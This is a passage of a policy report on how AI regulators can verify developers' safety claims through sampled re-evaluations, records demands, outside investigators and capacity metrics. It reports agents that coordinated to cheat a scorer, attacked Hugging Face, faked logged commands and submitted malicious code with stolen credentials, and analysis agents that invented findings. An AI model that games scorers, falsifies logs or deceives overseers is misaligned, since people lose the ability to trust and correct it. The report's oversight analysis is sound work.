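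When an agent misbehaves entirely inside its developer's systems, outsiders may not notice, whereas RubyGems had users and operators who could. The European AI Office cannot demand documents about an incident it does not know about, so it depends on developers to report such incidents, whatever its formal powers. Fines help only if the duty to report is clear and the developer has found the incident itself.

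The best-documented use of the Office's new powers is still its formal request for more information from OpenAI and Anthropic after the 2026 hacking incidents. The Office needed less expertise to see that the companies' documents were incomplete than it would need to find a flaw in a developer's evaluation or prove that a model is more dangerous than its developer believes. A harder test of the Office's technical judgement will come when a developer contests its order to change a model.

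### Comparing the two bodies

| | American testing centre | European AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $10 million a year | Within the Commission's budget; about €9 million put out to tender for technical help |
| Power | None over developers; tests their closed models by agreement | Can demand information and access, require changes and impose fines |
| Staff | Roughly 30 | More than 125 in 2025, including many who do not test models |
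| Published findings | Assessments of Chinese models until at least July 2026; none by November | Mainly guidelines; companies' Model Reports reach it in confidence |

If an American developer withheld a model, the centre could do little except wait for the White House to intervene, though it could still test open-weight models. The Office could order the developer to hand over the model, if the Act covered it, and hire contractors to test it. If a developer instead supplied slanted evidence, the centre has shown that it can produce its own results for comparison, but its government has made little use of them. The Office could act on such results but has not yet shown publicly that it can produce them.

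## Ways to use developers' knowledge and keep independent judgement

An agency can protect its judgement in several ways, each of which addresses a different weakness. Few agencies can afford all of them, so an agency needs to know what each one costs and how it can fail.

### A minimum level of in-house expertise

A government could define the minimum by what an agency's staff can do without a developer's help. Four tasks would cover most of an AI agency's technical work:

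- find the flaws that an outsider has planted in a mock system card
- rerun a developer's most important test and explain any difference in the result
- design a test for a risk that the developer left out
- defend a finding against questions from a hostile expert

An outside body, such as a national auditor or another country's institute, could set these exercises every year. If budget cuts had weakened the testing team, the results would show it before a real case went wrong.

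The evidence for such a rule is indirect. Nuclear regulators have competence standards, but it is hard to show that these prevent accidents. American road costs rose when experienced engineers retired. The main risk is that rehearsing would make staff good only at the exercise, so the examiners would have to keep changing the tasks as models change.

Staff numbers are easier to check but are a weaker measure of skill. In 2026, before its enforcement powers began, the European AI Office had 140 staff, 40 of them working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Lawfare reported that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, estimated that large jurisdictions might need hundreds of auditors, but called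 this a rough first approximation.

Stein and colleagues also suggested how to divide AI auditing between public bodies and private firms, based on nine auditing systems, most of them American, in fields such as aviation, telecommunications and finance. In those systems, public bodies did more of the auditing themselves where possible harm was severe and uncertain, the information was sensitive and companies' claims were expensive to verify. They would therefore have public bodies run the most safety-critical AI evaluations, especially those that need access to a model's internals. Private firms, under public oversight, could do security audits and test models through their ordinary interfaces. The study described who does the auditing in each industry but did not measure whether the audits worked.

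Governments can't match company pay. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that people with new PhDs who join AI companies often receive twice the limit on most American government salaries, and senior researchers five times or more. But an agency needs only dozens of good testers, and Britain has hired more than 100 technical staff. The Federation also notes that many senior researchers have sought university posts at drastically lower salaries because they want freedom in their research. A government can offer that freedom if it lets its staff publish. The American testing centre gave up this advantage when it stopped publishing. An agency that still can't hire enough people would do better to cover one risk well than to spread its staff across several.

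### Repeating a sample of developers' evaluations

An agency can check a developer's results by repeating some of the evaluations. It should choose at least some of these at random, after the developer has submitted its results, so that the developer can't prepare only the evaluations it expects the agency to repeat.

Suppose a developer submits 40 evaluations and repeating a slanted one always reveals the slant. The table gives the chance that the agency finds at least one slanted evaluation.

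| Evaluations repeated | If 8 of the 40 are slanted | If 2 of the 40 are slanted |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 69 percent | 24 percent |
| 10 | 92 percent | 44 percent |

An agency that repeats a small sample of a developer's evaluations is likely to notice a recurring problem but miss a single bad test. If the judgement that a model is safe to release depends on one evaluation, the agency should repeat that evaluation every time.

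Repeated tests can also reveal a bias too small to prove in any one evaluation, which was the problem with the German banks. If a developer's choices were neutral, about half of the repeats should show more danger than the developer reported and half less. In a set of ten repeats, nine or more would show more danger by chance only about 1 percent of the time. The agency has to use the developer's own settings for this comparison, because newer tools or a larger computing budget would raise the scores even if the developer's choices were neutral. It can then rerun the tests with a larger budget to find out how much the developer's elicitation missed.

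The European Central Bank's inspections of bank models show that this kind of checking can find a great deal. An agency that repeated every test would waste scarce skill. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), France's AI evaluation institute advises evaluators with limited resources to decide first what result would change the next step, and to begin with light tests. Staff also learn to run evaluations by repeating tests, so some of the time spent is training.

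Some tests, such as uplift studies, are too expensive to repeat because they need new participants, often scientists. An agency might instead watch the original study or reanalyse its raw data. Repeating a badly designed test can also produce the same wrong answer, and a model that recognises the developer's test will probably recognise the agency's copy.

### Power to demand records and testimony

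Regulators can find some omissions only by reading a company's internal records and questioning the people who wrote them. In October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, began using its powers to do both.

On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands of more than 50 pages each, covering security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies (Curi, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, 2026). Civil investigative demands work much like subpoenas and can require documents, information and testimony (New Hampshire Banking Department, *FTC authorizes compulsory process for AI-related products and services*). The FTC had opened its investigation that summer (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). On 26 October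 it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and a spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had also received such demands (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

Testimony allows follow-up questions, which help when a company's documents are technically correct but incomplete, but the questioner has to know enough to notice an evasive answer. An FTC lawyer might ask whether a model passed its safety tests, while a tester would ask how many attempts the model was given and who thought that was too few. The FTC could borrow testers from the American testing centre for these interviews.

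The FTC has power over unfair or deceptive practices that harm consumers. This power suits a case in which a company advertised safeguards that its own tests had shown to be weak, but it is less suited to a biological weapons risk that the company never misled its customers about.

The FTC has not said what the demands have produced, so Europe has the longer record. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of the most capable models. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received the requests.

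The Commission's later questions to OpenAI and Anthropic were more specific. It asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The question about monitoring suggests that somebody at the Office follows the technical research, but the companies will still supply the answers. Uuk also reports that three civil society groups warned European leaders in an open letter that the law's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The groups urged the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing use and evaluation results.

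Demands for records can be slow and expensive to enforce. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said enforcing a demand "is itself litigation and expensive", and that he would sue without waiting for a response if he already had enough evidence (MLex's *US FTC's Ferguson warns of consequences if companies ignore subpoenas*). An agency may also receive more documents than its staff can read, and companies that expect demands may tell employees to stop writing down their doubts.

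A company that thinks an investigation is political will probably answer through its lawyers and volunteer nothing. Anthropic warned investors that it would probably keep facing disproportionate government scrutiny. That complaint is less convincing for the FTC's investigation because the FTC also subpoenaed OpenAI, although by late October Anthropic was the only company the FTC had named as receiving demands for testimony.

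An agency can also demand information simply to learn, without accusing anyone. In 2025 the FTC ordered seven chatbot companies to explain, among other things, how they reduce harm to children and enforce their own rules. It had earlier ordered five companies to describe investments and partnerships between AI developers and cloud providers, partly so that it could understand these deals better itself.

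Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, would make this kind of learning permanent. Under a plan she first proposed with two colleagues in 2023, developers would have to register their most advanced models with a national government. They would disclose in confidence the computing power and data they used, the tests they ran and what they knew about the model's risks, and would face penalties for fraud or incomplete answers. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, so the government could stop sales by suspending the registration. Hadfield wants the registry's staff to build expertise from all developers' disclosures. The theory of absorptive capacity implies that staff would learn much less if they only filed the forms, so some of them should also run tests.

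### What outsiders found in the Hugging Face break-in

Governments can also rely on outside assessors. The best test of this approach so far is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August studying how its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

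OpenAI had given hacking tasks, some impossible by mistake, to tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep apart. About 1,200 of them found a shared message board inside a system for installing software. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about how to cheat, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. It also found that agents had faked some of the commands recorded in about 7 percent of the transcripts. The faked entries METR found were small experiments, but they mean an agency can't assume a developer's logs are accurate, even if the developer is honest.

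The investigators' findings improved as they got more access. OpenAI planned a single two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps in its drafts, OpenAI invited the team back twice and provided a broader set of 1,196 transcripts. METR then took 100 random messages from the board, tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it, and estimated from the results that the transcripts captured a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity there. A regulator could use the same check whenever a company holds two separate records of the same events.

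OpenAI also let the team question nine of its researchers and use a model without the usual filters on hacking topics, which METR called crucial. But the team couldn't run the unreleased model that produced 1,074 of the 1,196 transcripts. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and also closed it to its own researchers.

The seven questions METR and OpenAI agreed on did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training produced the behaviour or whether OpenAI's remedies would work. A regulator deciding whether to restrict a model would need answers to all three. METR believes an investigation into the causes could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

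### Whether outside assessors are independent

OpenAI didn't pay METR for the investigation, but it provided about $400,000 of free computing and could remove non-public information from the report. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30. METR said OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

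METR's investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They acknowledged that this affected their judgement when drafting and editing, but they stood by their conclusions. In an online discussion of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one reader argued that nobody should call it independent, because OpenAI could refuse access next time. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access that American transport accident investigators have, by law if necessary. Another reader thought the report had many limits but was much better than having only the company's account.

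METR published facts that embarrassed OpenAI, so depending on OpenAI for access did not make its work worthless. But outsiders can't easily measure how that dependence affected what METR chose to emphasise. Governments could reduce the pressure on assessors by giving them a legal right of access, paying them from public funds or a levy on all developers, and limiting redactions to defined categories such as trade secrets and security flaws. They could also require assessors to give the regulator their unredacted reports.

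Even when an assessor is fully independent, the expertise stays with the assessor and not the agency. The three people who now understand the message board best all work outside government. An agency could ask to send one of its own testers, as long as the tester takes part in the analysis and isn't just briefed at the end.

### Federally funded research centres

The Federation of American Scientists has proposed using assessors that take no money from developers. It wants the Defense Department to let some federally funded research and development centres, which universities or non-profit organisations run for a government sponsor, independently check the classified process for testing AI models' hacking ability. The agencies would keep the final decision, and the National Security Agency's decisions would get an outside check, which they now lack.

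The centres' agreements with their sponsors restrict outside work, so the centres have no financial reason to please a developer. The Federation acknowledges that another layer of review takes time and money, but considers this manageable because the centres it names already have secure buildings and technical staff. These centres include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.

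In its earlier proposal for a national AI laboratory, however, the Federation judged that the Software Engineering Institute's AI work focused on defence and did not cover the comprehensive evaluation of frontier models. The two proposals are compatible if the institute checks only hacking tests, but biological risks would probably need a different centre.

Recent centres have taken about 18 months to set up, and developers may release several generations of models in that time. The Federation estimated that a small centre would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year, which is more than the American testing centre's whole budget. The Software Engineering Institute, with about 700 staff, costs about $130 million a year.

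Federal rules require the agency that sponsors a research centre to have enough expertise to evaluate it, so a centre can't completely replace in-house testers. A centre also replaces dependence on developers with dependence on a sponsor, which could cut the centre's work if its findings were unwelcome. The White House's treatment of its own testing centre in 2026 makes that a realistic worry. Under the current American framework, a centre would still get access to an unreleased model only if the developer agreed to take part.

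### Contracts and secondments that leave skills behind

Because contractors and secondees leave, agencies should plan from the first day what knowledge will stay. The National Audit Office advises specifying in the contract which skills civil servants will learn. This suits AI testing well because an agency can check whether its staff have learned them. It could withhold the last part of a contractor's fee until its own staff have run the test on a new model without help. The contract should also give the agency the code, the raw results and the right to change the test.

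The European Commission has a good opportunity to have contractors teach its staff, since its tender for outside help includes a separate part on evaluating AI agents. Contractors are likely to charge more for teaching and may refuse to hand over methods they sell elsewhere. The agency also has to release staff from other work to learn.

A secondee could spend the first months running tests with permanent colleagues and the last months watching them run the tests alone. The final months also need tighter rules on conflicts of interest. Von Knebel cites evidence that commissioners who later took jobs in industry became more supportive of it in their last year in office. In their final months, secondees could stay out of decisions about any developer and teach instead. A ban on returning to the industry would be safer, but von Knebel warns that such bans make it harder to recruit talented people.

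These terms fail if the agency assigns no one to learn from the secondee, or if the only colleague who learned the method resigns soon after. At least two permanent staff should therefore learn each important test.

### What small countries gain from the international network

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the network of AI safety institutes, has ten members, from large bodies such as the British institute to smaller participants such as Kenya. In 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance on good practice. According to AISI, it covers how to choose tests, keep results comparable, elicit a model's full ability and keep useful logs.

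Some members also contribute their own expertise. Singapore's institute wrote about testing a complete AI system instead of only the model inside it, Canada's about what evaluators should publish, and France's about working with limited resources. Writing guidance takes knowledge, but it doesn't show that an institute can run a difficult evaluation. It also gives little evidence of what the members that wrote nothing have learned.

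The network could check whether its smaller institutes are learning by having every member test the same open-weight model and submit its results before seeing anyone else's. Members that got different results could then work out why together. If the smaller institutes improved from one round to the next, they would be learning from the network. If they only endorsed a finding that Britain or the United States had already published, they would be adopting the conclusion along with any mistake in it. Several governments might then appear to have confirmed a result that only one had tested.

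Sharing also works worst for the most dangerous subjects. Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible but would withhold sensitive details, such as test questions about chemical and biological weapons. Withholding them is sensible, but a small institute that receives only the conclusions can't check them. Members could share the details through secure channels, but that requires security clearances and trust between governments. Developers may also object to their information leaving the country.

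For a small country, the network is still probably the cheapest source of knowledge that doesn't come from a developer. The country could specialise in one area, such as testing models in its own languages, and exchange that work for results it can't produce itself.

### Using AI to replace scarce staff

METR's investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they used agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis. The agents produced well over a thousand pages, and METR said such an investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without them. An understaffed agency would be tempted to conclude from this that it needs fewer testers.

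METR's use of AI agents for analysis suggests that regulators would need their own expertise to check such work. One of METR's analysis agents overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, and Sol's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second agent's review suggested that the first account might have overstated the problem. The investigators could notice such errors because they knew what deception by an agent looks like. An official without that knowledge might have accepted both accounts.

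Sol had also taken part in the attack, so METR was using a model to investigate copies of itself. METR saw no sign that Sol lied in its analysis but wasn't confident it would have noticed.

OpenAI also controlled how fast the investigators could work. It first limited them to 40 million tokens a minute and eventually raised the limit tenfold. Investigating this one incident took $400,000 of computing, equal to 4 percent of the American testing centre's annual budget. If an agency relies on a developer's model for its investigations, the developer can slow them by raising the price or lowering the usage limit, even if the law guarantees the agency access to records.

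Agencies can reduce these risks without giving up the tools. They could use another company's model for the analysis, or run an open-weight model on their own computers so that no developer can withdraw it. They should also hide known cases of misbehaviour in the material and count how many the tool finds. If it finds 45 out of 50, its true success rate on similar cases could be from about 78 to 97 percent. Agencies will still need experts to write realistic cases for this check, though AI tools let those experts review much more material.

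### How to tell whether judgement is weakening

Four measures would give early warning of a decline in an agency's expertise, although the public data for them are thin.

| Measure | Warning sign | Public data as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions that rest on the agency's own tests | The share falls while decisions increase | Some test reports, but no full list of decisions |
| Recorded disagreements with developers | Several years with none, or only disputes about wording | System cards to compare with published British findings |
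| Time needed to repeat a developer's result | It takes longer each year, or longer than the time before release | Release and publication dates, but not working time |
| What survives a key departure | A test stops when its designer leaves | Staff totals and some public code, but no turnover by skill |

An agency could improve the first figure by running many trivial tests, so it should count only decisions that matter, such as whether to request a change to a model. It should also record what it would have decided without the developer's evidence. If it would usually have decided nothing, it depends on the developer, however many tests it runs.

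An agency might have no disagreements with developers if their reports were excellent. But an agency that repeats ten evaluations a year and never finds a significant difference should have outsiders check its methods. Peru's communications and energy regulators publish a table of the comments they received on a proposal and explain why they accepted or rejected each one, according to von Knebel. An AI agency could record its disagreements the same way, by listing the main claims in a system card and explaining why it accepted or rejected each one, leaving out sensitive details.

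The time needed to repeat a result is the simplest measure to collect. An American tester who needs 40 days to repeat an evaluation can't use the result in a 30-day review, even if the result is correct. Publication dates are a poor substitute, because the 25 days between GPT-6 Astra's release and the British report on it include time for writing and review.

An agency could measure how well its testing ability would survive a staff departure by listing its essential tests and counting those that at least two permanent employees have run in the past six months. It could publish the total without naming the tests. A legislature would then see the total fall while an employee who could run the affected test was still there to train a replacement.
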